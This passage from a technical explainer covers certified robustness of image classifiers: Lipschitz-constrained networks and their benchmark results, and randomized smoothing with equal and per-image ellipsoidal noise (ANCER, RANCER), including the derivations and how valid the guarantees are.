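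How much this matters depends on the number of pieces and dimensions. In the plane, a few pieces are enough. Let

$$M(x)=\max_i\,u_i\cdot x,$$

where the $u_i$ are ten unit vectors at angles of 0°, 10° and so on up to 90°. The boundary is the same as that of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ and the constant is still 1. Every shortest path to the corner is now within 5° of some gradient, so the certified radius is at least $\cos 5°$, or 99.6%, of the boundary distance. At the point $(1,0.9)$, it rises from 1 to 1.34. But if many perpendicular faces meet at a corner, the number of vectors needed to come within 5° of every direction grows exponentially with the number of faces.

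Leino tested the effect of size by training small MaxMin networks to separate two classes of points around such a corner in the plane. Two hidden units can represent a boundary that leaves every point robust, but the global constant fails to certify many of them. Twenty units certified more, and 200 were needed to certify nearly all. The geometry probably requires less than this hundredfold increase, since ten pieces suffice in principle. Leino's networks had to learn the shape through training, and their single hidden layer can't compute the maximum above exactly.

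The smaller networks also blunted the corner in the boundary. A blunted boundary is easier to certify but fits the data less well, so the limitation can appear as lower accuracy instead of as robust images without certificates. Leino adds that training rounds off the level sets only near training images. A new image near a similar corner could be classified correctly and robustly but not be certified.

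Leino's proposed remedy is to design smooth activations that preserve gradient length. LipNeXt still uses a piecewise linear activation, but near the end it takes the Euclidean norm of each channel across all pixels. The resulting score has curved level sets, so his theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lai and colleagues used their reflection layers in a network called BRONet. The next table compares it with GloRo and LipNeXt on CIFAR-10. The figures for BRONet come from the comparison by Hu and colleagues. The networks in the last two rows were also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

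| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | – | 77.0% | 58.4% | – |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, synthetic images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

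The comparison doesn't include accuracy under attack, so it can't show how many of the uncertified images are vulnerable. For the largest LipNeXt, at most 11% of the test images are classified correctly but not certified at 0.14. For GloRo this share was 18.6%, and attacks succeeded on 7.8% of the test images.

On the full ImageNet dataset with 1,000 classes, BRONet classified 49.3% of images correctly and certified 37.6% at radius 0.14. LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% and 41.2%. Its lead in certified accuracy shrinks to 0.5 percentage points against BRONet trained with extra synthetic images, which certified 40.7%. At radius 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier 1-Lipschitz network.

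Larger networks improve ordinary accuracy more than certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt at several sizes on 400 ImageNet classes, with a radius of 1. Making the layers four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and going to 128 layers brought no further gain.

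### What the constraint costs

A small constant restricts the margins, though not the possible boundaries. If two images of different classes are a distance $r$ apart and the margin has constant $L$, their margins add up to at most $Lr$. With $L=1$ and a distance of 4.58, at least one of the margins is at most 2.29, which with two classes limits the softmax probability of that image's correct class to 91%. The usual cross-entropy loss therefore can't approach zero on both images, however well the network separates them.

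Training with a large Lipschitz constant concentrates on correcting errors, while training with a small one keeps widening the margins of images that are already correct. Suppose that the margin is $L$ times the signed distance to the decision boundary, and compare an image 0.5 inside its correct region with one 0.5 on the wrong side of the boundary. With $L=1$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is only 1.6 times as large for the misclassified image as for the other. With $L=15.8$, GloRo's bound on CIFAR-10, it is 2,700 times as large.

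GloRo doesn't fix the Lipschitz constant in advance, and its networks had larger constants where the target radius was smaller. The bound on the constant was 2.3 for a radius of 1.58 on MNIST and 15.8 for a radius of 0.14 on CIFAR-10. In both cases, an image needs a margin of roughly two to four to be certified.

Lai and colleagues address the problem with a different loss, which enlarges the margins of most images and pushes less on a margin as it grows. They also argue that Lipschitz networks have limited capacity, so at least a certain share of training images must have small margins. This is compatible with the Voronoi theorem, which allows any Lipschitz function, however many parameters a network would need to represent it. Leino cites work by Bubeck and Sellke showing that fitting data with a small Lipschitz constant can take far more parameters than fitting it with no limit on the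 constant. The gains from enlarging LipNeXt are consistent with this.

The loss of accuracy depends strongly on the radius and also varies between datasets. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is 57.0% accurate when trained for radius 0.14 but 41.0% accurate when trained for radius 1. At radius 0.14, GloRo lost almost nine points on CIFAR-10 but less than half a point on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ordinary network was already inaccurate.

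Underfitting no longer seems to be the main obstacle for the largest networks on small datasets. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without adding data, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%, which they attribute to overfitting. Adding synthetic images, with no change to the architecture, raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%, so much of its earlier shortfall came from poor generalization to new images.

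## Randomized smoothing and guarantees that differ by direction

All the certificates so far need an upper bound on the network's slope, and for large ordinary networks that bound is usually too loose to be useful. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by averaging. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common class. The class probabilities of this new, smoothed classifier change slowly however steep the original (base) network is.

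Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the certified radius for Gaussian noise in 2019. Eiras and colleagues give a short proof of this radius based on Lipschitz constants. The proof extends an argument by Salman and colleagues and also leads to ellipsoidal guarantees.

### Why noise limits the slope

Let the noise on each pixel be normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $f(z)$ be 1 if the base network assigns $z$ to a given class and 0 otherwise. The smoothed probability of that class is

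$$p(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma s)\big],$$

where $s$ is a vector of independent standard normal values. When $x$ moves along a unit vector $u$, this probability changes at the rate

$$u\cdot\nabla p(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma s)\,(u\cdot s)\big].$$

The base network could be anything, so the proof uses the $f$ that maximizes this rate for a given $p$. This $f$ is 1 where $u\cdot s$ is largest and 0 elsewhere, so the class occupies a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to $u$. The maximum rate is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ because a standard normal value is below 1.28 with 90% probability.

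This limit is highest at $p=0.5$ and falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The derivative of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, which cancels this dependence on $p$. The transformed score $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any base network.

The certificate follows as before. If the winning class has probability $p_A$ and every other class has at most $p_B$, the difference between their transformed scores has a constant of at most $2/\sigma$, so the certified radius is

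$$\frac\sigma2\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.05$, the certified radius is 0.73. If only $p_A$ is known, $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$ and the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is 0.64.

The transformation increases the certified radius without changing any prediction. With $p_A=0.99$, the transformed score certifies a radius of $2.3\sigma$. Using $p$ itself as the score, with its largest slope, $0.4/\sigma$, as the Lipschitz constant, would certify only $1.2\sigma$.

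### The cost of sampling

Practitioners cannot compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so they estimate it from noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence limit. Eiras and colleagues use 100,000 copies per image and accept a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and the sample size limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower limit on $p_A$ is 0.99993, which certifies a radius of $3.8\sigma$. With 10,000 copies, the maximum radius is $3.2\sigma$.

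Certifying an image on one GPU took 1.6 seconds for a small network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take more than four hours, compared with 0.4 seconds using the global constants of Leino and colleagues.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. For one family of base networks trained on noisy, adversarially perturbed images, Eiras and colleagues report 82% accuracy at the best of four noise levels and 45% at the highest, $\sigma=1$.

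Using the runner-up's probability helps most when the votes are spread over many classes. With $p_A=0.4$ and $p_B=0.1$, the formula certifies $0.51\sigma$, while $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is negative and certifies nothing. But this requires confidence limits for several classes at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work wrongly divided the permitted error between only two classes. Dividing it among all 1,000 ImageNet classes is valid but makes the limits looser. The paper instead uses a small initial sample to group the unlikely classes, which typically leaves three to five groups to test.

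### Exact for flat boundaries, loose for curved ones

The proof also shows why $p_A$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Suppose the base network's boundary is flat and at distance $D$ from the input. A noisy copy stays on the input's side with probability $\Phi(D/\sigma)$, so the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\Phi(D/\sigma))=D$. The smoothed classifier has the same boundary as the base network, because at any point of a flat boundary half the noise falls on each side. The certificate is therefore exact, and any formula that gave a larger radius for the same $p_A$ would be wrong for this network.

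For the same $p_A$, the smoothed classifier's prediction can hold over a much larger distance when the boundary is curved than when it is flat. Suppose a base network with 3,072 inputs predicts class A inside a ball of radius $57.1\sigma$ and class B outside it. At the ball's centre, 99% of noisy copies stay inside, so the certified radius is $2.3\sigma$. The smoothed classifier changes its prediction about $13.6\sigma$ from the centre, where half the copies fall outside, so the looseness ratio is nearly 6. The transformed score is flat at the centre and falls at an average rate of only $0.17/\sigma$ on the way to the boundary, but the certificate is based on the worst-case rate of $1/\sigma$.

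Smoothing has also moved the boundary in this example. It is $57.1\sigma$ from the centre for the base network and $13.6\sigma$ for the smoothed classifier. The noise has a typical length of $55.4\sigma$, so a small shift of the input pushes many noisy copies out of the ball. A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and its radius guarantees nothing about a single run of the base network.

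More information about the smoothed classifier can rule out the flat boundary. Mohapatra and colleagues also use the gradient of the smoothed probability, which is zero at the ball's centre but not near a flat boundary. However, Eiras and colleagues describe the improvement over the basic method on trained networks as marginal.

### Adding the base network's own constant

Delattre and colleagues use the network's own Lipschitz constant to get a slope limit below $1/\sigma$. The worst case in the proof is a network whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, which a network with a finite Lipschitz constant can't do. If the network's output probabilities have constant $L$, the steepest possible change is a ramp of width $1/L$. Delattre and colleagues prove that this ramp is the new worst case and calculate the slope limit from it. The smoothing has to average the network's probabilities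 instead of its votes, because votes still jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

Blurring a sudden jump with uniform noise of width $1/L$ also produces a ramp of that width, so the Lipschitz condition has the same effect as extra noise. Delattre and colleagues illustrate their result with $\sigma=0.12$ and $L=4$. In the two-class case with $p_A=0.9$, applying the new slope limit all the way to the boundary raises the certified radius from 0.154 to 0.180, a 17% increase. The gain shrinks as $p_A$ approaches 1 or as $\sigma$ grows.

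In practice, one has to choose which $L$ to use. Delattre and colleagues compared the layer product bound with estimates of the local constant, which they obtained by searching for steep places within 0.15 of an input. LiResNet is designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, while ResNet-110 is an ordinary residual network.

| Network | Noise in training | Local estimate | Layer product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
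| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.12 | 11 | 13 |
| LiResNet | 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 0.12 | 27 | 1.0 trillion |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 3.2 trillion |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 132 billion |

Training with noise makes ResNet-110 about 60 times less steep near its inputs, but the layer product bound shows no such trend. With a bound in the billions, the ramp is practically a jump and the radius is the same as before. The LiResNet trained with the most noise has a bound of 6, which is small enough to help, but it increases the radius by only about 8% when $\sigma=0.12$ and $p_A=0.9$.

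Delattre and colleagues also computed certified accuracy from the local estimates and found that it came much closer to accuracy under attack. They present this as an approximation that helps explain the gap, since a search for steep places gives no upper bound on the local constant. Even a proven local bound wouldn't be enough, because the theorem requires $L$ to hold wherever noisy copies may land. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma=0.12$ has a typical length of 6.7, more than 40 times the radius of the balls they searched. The accuracy under attack is also uncertain because they did not attack the smoothed classifier directly, which they expect made it look somewhat more robust than it is.

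### From balls to ellipsoids

Nothing in the proof requires the same amount of noise on every pixel. Let pixel $i$ have noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and measure each pixel's change in units of its own noise. In these units all the noise is standard normal, so the ordinary certificate applies with $\sigma=1$. Converting back to pixel values gives

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}\;\le\;R,\qquad R=\tfrac12\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

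The perturbations that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid with half-axes $\sigma_iR$. The shortest half-axis is the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid, so it is the certified radius against an attacker who can choose any direction.

The transformed score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to the weighted length on the left. The dual norm multiplies each entry of the gradient by $\sigma_i$, so the slope along pixel $i$ is at most $1/\sigma_i$. Pixels with more noise therefore have a lower limit on their slope, and the guarantee allows larger changes to them.

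*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this change of units. The result converts any certificate based on equal noise into one based on unequal noise, including certificates for Laplace or uniform noise and for $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. It also allows correlated noise, which tilts the ellipsoid. However, a full correlation matrix for an ImageNet photograph would have about 23 billion entries, so the paper uses independent noise in practice.

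Whether unequal noise helps depends on the boundary. For a point in the plane at distance 1 from a vertical boundary, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ in both coordinates gives a certificate that is a disc of radius 1, which is exact. Raising the vertical noise to 5 leaves $p_A$ unchanged, because vertical noise moves points parallel to the boundary. The certificate becomes an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 10, which contains the disc.

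If the boundary turns by 45 degrees but stays at the same distance, much of the strong vertical noise crosses it, and $p_A$ falls from 0.98 to 0.61. The half-axes shrink to 0.14 and 1.41. The ellipse then covers a fifth of the disc's area, and its guarantee in the worst direction is a seventh of what equal noise would give.

### Fitting the noise to each image

ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, chooses the noise separately for each image. It starts from the single noise level that gives the image the largest certified ball, then adjusts the level separately for each pixel and colour channel to increase the volume of the certified ellipsoid. Another term in the objective rewards a larger ball inside the ellipsoid. ANCER runs 100 optimisation steps, using 100 noisy copies of the image in each, and then certifies the result with a fresh sample.

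The next table shows results for base networks trained with Gaussian noise and with MACER, a training method that directly enlarges the certified radius. The figure at each radius is the best across several noise levels. Misclassified images count as zero in the averages, and the volume radius is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid.

| Base network | Noise at certification | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Average radius | Average volume radius |
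|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | Fixed | 51% | 27% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Fitted, equal in all pixels | 62% | 39% | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| | Fitted per pixel | 77% | 53% | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | Fixed | 59% | 37% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| | Fitted, equal in all pixels | 66% | 40% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| | Fitted per pixel | 67% | 34% | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian | Fixed | 56% | 41% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
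| | Fitted, equal in all pixels | 59% | 46% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| | Fitted per pixel | 70% | 62% | 1.81 | 1.98 |

For the first network, more than half of the increase in average radius comes from fitting a single noise level to each image, applied equally in every direction. On ImageNet, most of the increase comes from varying the noise by direction.

It's surprising that the ball grows at all, because if the boundary were flat, equal noise would already certify the exact distance to it, and unequal noise could at best match that. To investigate, Eiras and colleagues split the ball's radius into two factors, the smallest noise level and $R$. The smallest noise level was about the same as with equal noise, but $R$ was considerably larger, which means the network became more confident even though ANCER never lowers any pixel's noise below its starting level.

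Eiras and colleagues attribute this to better alignment between the noise and the decision boundary. But near a flat boundary, extra noise can only reduce confidence, so the increase must come from curvature or from the way the network reacts to the pattern of noise. The optimiser adjusts 3,072 noise levels to make the network more confident, and the resulting pattern may well contain features that the network responds to.

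ANCER adds most of its extra noise to background pixels. The ellipsoids are less elongated than one might expect. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, the largest noise level was at most about five times the smallest.

### Rotating the axes

With separate noise for each pixel, the ellipsoid can extend along individual pixels but not along a pattern that involves many pixels at once. A long ellipse parallel to the diagonal boundary above would contain the disc, but per-pixel noise can't produce such an ellipse because its axes are tilted.

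In *RANCER*, Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues use rotated noise axes for each image, given by the eigenvectors of the Hessian of the loss (the matrix of its second derivatives). ANCER's optimisation then sets the noise level along each axis. If the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors, the certificate applies to the rotated perturbation $U^\top\delta$. The published formula omits this rotation.

On CIFAR-10, RANCER certified 48% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 43% for ANCER. Its average radius was also larger (0.53 versus 0.46), as was its average volume radius (0.80 versus 0.72). These figures are well below those in ANCER's paper, apparently because Rumezhak and colleagues tested only a low noise level. Their fixed-noise baseline certified 1% at radius 0.5, while the best fixed noise in the earlier tests certified 51%. It's unclear whether rotation would help as much at higher noise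 levels.

The Hessian determines only a few of the axes. The network is a ResNet-18, which normally uses ReLU units, so its scores are linear near almost any input. All the curvature of the loss then comes from the softmax step, and with ten classes the Hessian has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. The other 3,063 axes are arbitrary and depend on the numerical routine. The improvement may still be real, because those nine axes cover all the directions in which the differences between scores change near the image. Using the eigenvalues as noise levels gave too much noise and worse results.

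Certification took 19.1 seconds per image, compared with 7.7 for ANCER on the same hardware. The method also has to store a rotation matrix with 9.4 million entries for every image. At four bytes per entry, that is 38 megabytes per image and nearly 380 gigabytes for the CIFAR-10 test set.

### Keeping the guarantee valid

When a system fits the noise to each image, its certificates may not guarantee its predictions. The certificate for an image $x$ covers only the smoothed classifier that uses the noise fitted to $x$. If an attacker submits a perturbed image $x'$, the system fits new noise to $x'$ and therefore uses a different classifier, which may predict a different class even if $x'$ is within the certified region.

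Hong and colleagues note that noise with a non-zero mean leaves the certificate's formula unchanged, and they suggest choosing the mean to increase the network's confidence. In an extreme case, a program could predict an image's class and pick the mean that moves the image onto a typical member of that class. The base network's confidence would then be close to 1 on every image, and every certified radius would be large, even if a tiny perturbation could change the program's prediction. The theorem of Hong and colleagues rules this out by requiring the same noise distribution at $x$ and $x+\delta$, so a real system must also meet that condition.

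ANCER and RANCER address the problem by storing all previous inputs with their predicted classes and certified regions, an idea that Alfarra and colleagues introduced for ball-shaped certificates. If a new input lies inside a stored region but receives a different class, the system abstains. If the input lies outside the stored regions of other classes but its certified region overlaps one of them, the system shrinks the new region until they no longer touch. Memory use and the time per check therefore grow with the number of inputs.

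This procedure prevents contradictions between certificates, but it gives a weaker guarantee than usual. A small perturbation can still turn a correct prediction into a refusal to answer. The order of the inputs also matters. If the perturbed image arrives before the original, no stored region covers it, and the system may misclassify it. A fixed smoothed classifier would protect that image whether or not it had seen the original. Eiras and colleagues never found a test image inside another class's region, but ordinary test images are far apart, while an attacker would choose a point inside the region.

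Using the same ellipsoid for every image could avoid these problems. Eiras and colleagues tried this by averaging all their fitted noise levels, on a network trained with $\sigma=1$. The shared ellipsoid certified 21% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 35% for equal noise in every direction. The average volume radius also fell, from 0.57 to 0.38. This result suggests that ANCER's gains depend on fitting the noise to each image, although the average of the fitted shapes isn't necessarily the best shared shape.

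Hong and colleagues describe three ways to generate the noise levels, two of them based on neural networks. The three methods trade computation against the quality of the result. They report relative improvements in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii, equivalent to going from 10% to about 28%. Typical gains are likely to be smaller, because this is the largest improvement they found and accuracy is usually low at those radii.

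### What volume measures

A larger region can have a smaller worst-case radius, as the earlier ellipse with half-axes 0.5 and 10 showed, and maximising the volume can produce such a region. Suppose a flat boundary in the plane lies at distance 1 in the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The largest ellipse with horizontal and vertical axes that doesn't cross it has half-axes of 0.88 and 1.18. Its area is 4% larger than that of the disc of radius 1, but its worst-case radius is 12% smaller.

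ANCER's results show the same trade-off. For the MACER network, the average volume radius rose from 1.01 to 1.48, but certified accuracy at radius 1 fell from 40% to 34%. When Eiras and colleagues used uniform noise to certify ImageNet networks against $\ell_1$ perturbations, the average volume radius rose from 0.73 to 1.51, while the average radius in the worst direction stayed at 0.73.

ANCER's objective includes a term that rewards a larger inner ball, which is meant to protect the worst case. On CIFAR-10, ANCER's ball was at least as large as those of the other two methods for 83% of images with the Gaussian-trained network, but for only 50% with the MACER-trained one.

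In thousands of dimensions, raw volumes also exaggerate differences. For the Gaussian-trained network on CIFAR-10, the average volume radius is 22% larger than the average radius. An ellipsoid with that ratio has about $10^{268}$ times the volume of the ball inside it, although its half-axes are typically only 22% longer than the shortest one. The volume radius is the better number to report because it avoids this exaggeration.

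But the volume radius can overstate how large a random perturbation the certificate covers. Take an ellipsoid in which half of the 3,072 half-axes have length 0.5 and the other half have length 10. Its volume radius is 2.24. A perturbation in a random direction has about half its squared length along the short axes, so it leaves the ellipsoid at a length of about 0.71, which is much closer to the worst case of 0.5 than to the volume radius.

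Some of the certified volume may also be useless, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A guarantee that one pixel can change by 10 covers no more valid images than a guarantee that it can change by 1.

When no attacker chooses the direction, other properties of the certified region's shape matter more than its shortest half-axis. If a camera adds more noise to some pixels than to others, an ellipsoid with matching proportions is more useful than a ball whose radius equals the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis. A change in brightness shifts all pixels together, so the relevant quantity is how far the region extends in that direction. A larger volume doesn't guarantee an improvement in either case.

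### Classes shaped like ellipsoids

Ellipsoids can also describe the classes rather than the guarantee. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models each class as a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and covariance. Its classifier picks the class whose ellipsoid is nearest, measuring distance relative to the class's spread in each direction and adjusting for the ellipsoid's size and the class's frequency. This is quadratic discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method.

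The difference between any two class scores is a quadratic function, so its curvature is known exactly. Let $m$ be the margin, $2c$ the greatest gradient length among the score differences at the input, and $\lambda$ a number such that no score difference has a second derivative below $-2\lambda$ in any direction. Then the certified radius is

$$\frac{m}{c+\sqrt{c^2+\lambda m}}.$$

This is the curvature certificate described earlier, but without its main weakness, the loose curvature bound built from layer norms. If the winning class is at least as spread out as every rival in every direction, $\lambda$ is zero and the radius is the margin divided by the largest gradient length.

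The guarantee is still a ball, and it can still be loose when the function varies differently in different directions. At the point $(0,9)$ on the stretched ellipse, the formula certifies a radius of 0.36, while the true radius is 0.43. The bound is loose here because the formula treats the steepest slope and the sharpest downward curve as if they occurred in the same direction, when they are perpendicular.

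Classes of photographs aren't Gaussian, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues first use a pretrained encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of features. They prove that certified accuracy falls only gradually as the distribution of these features departs from a mixture of Gaussians. A poor fit affects how many images the classifier labels correctly and certifies, but the radius formula remains valid in the feature space.

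The encoder makes a Lipschitz constant necessary again, because a certified radius in the feature space must be divided by the encoder's constant to give a radius for the image. With a constant of 20, a feature radius of 1 gives an image radius of only 0.05. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that matches or exceeds the best earlier methods with little computation. Those figures are guarantees only to the extent that the encoder's constant is a proven upper bound around each image.
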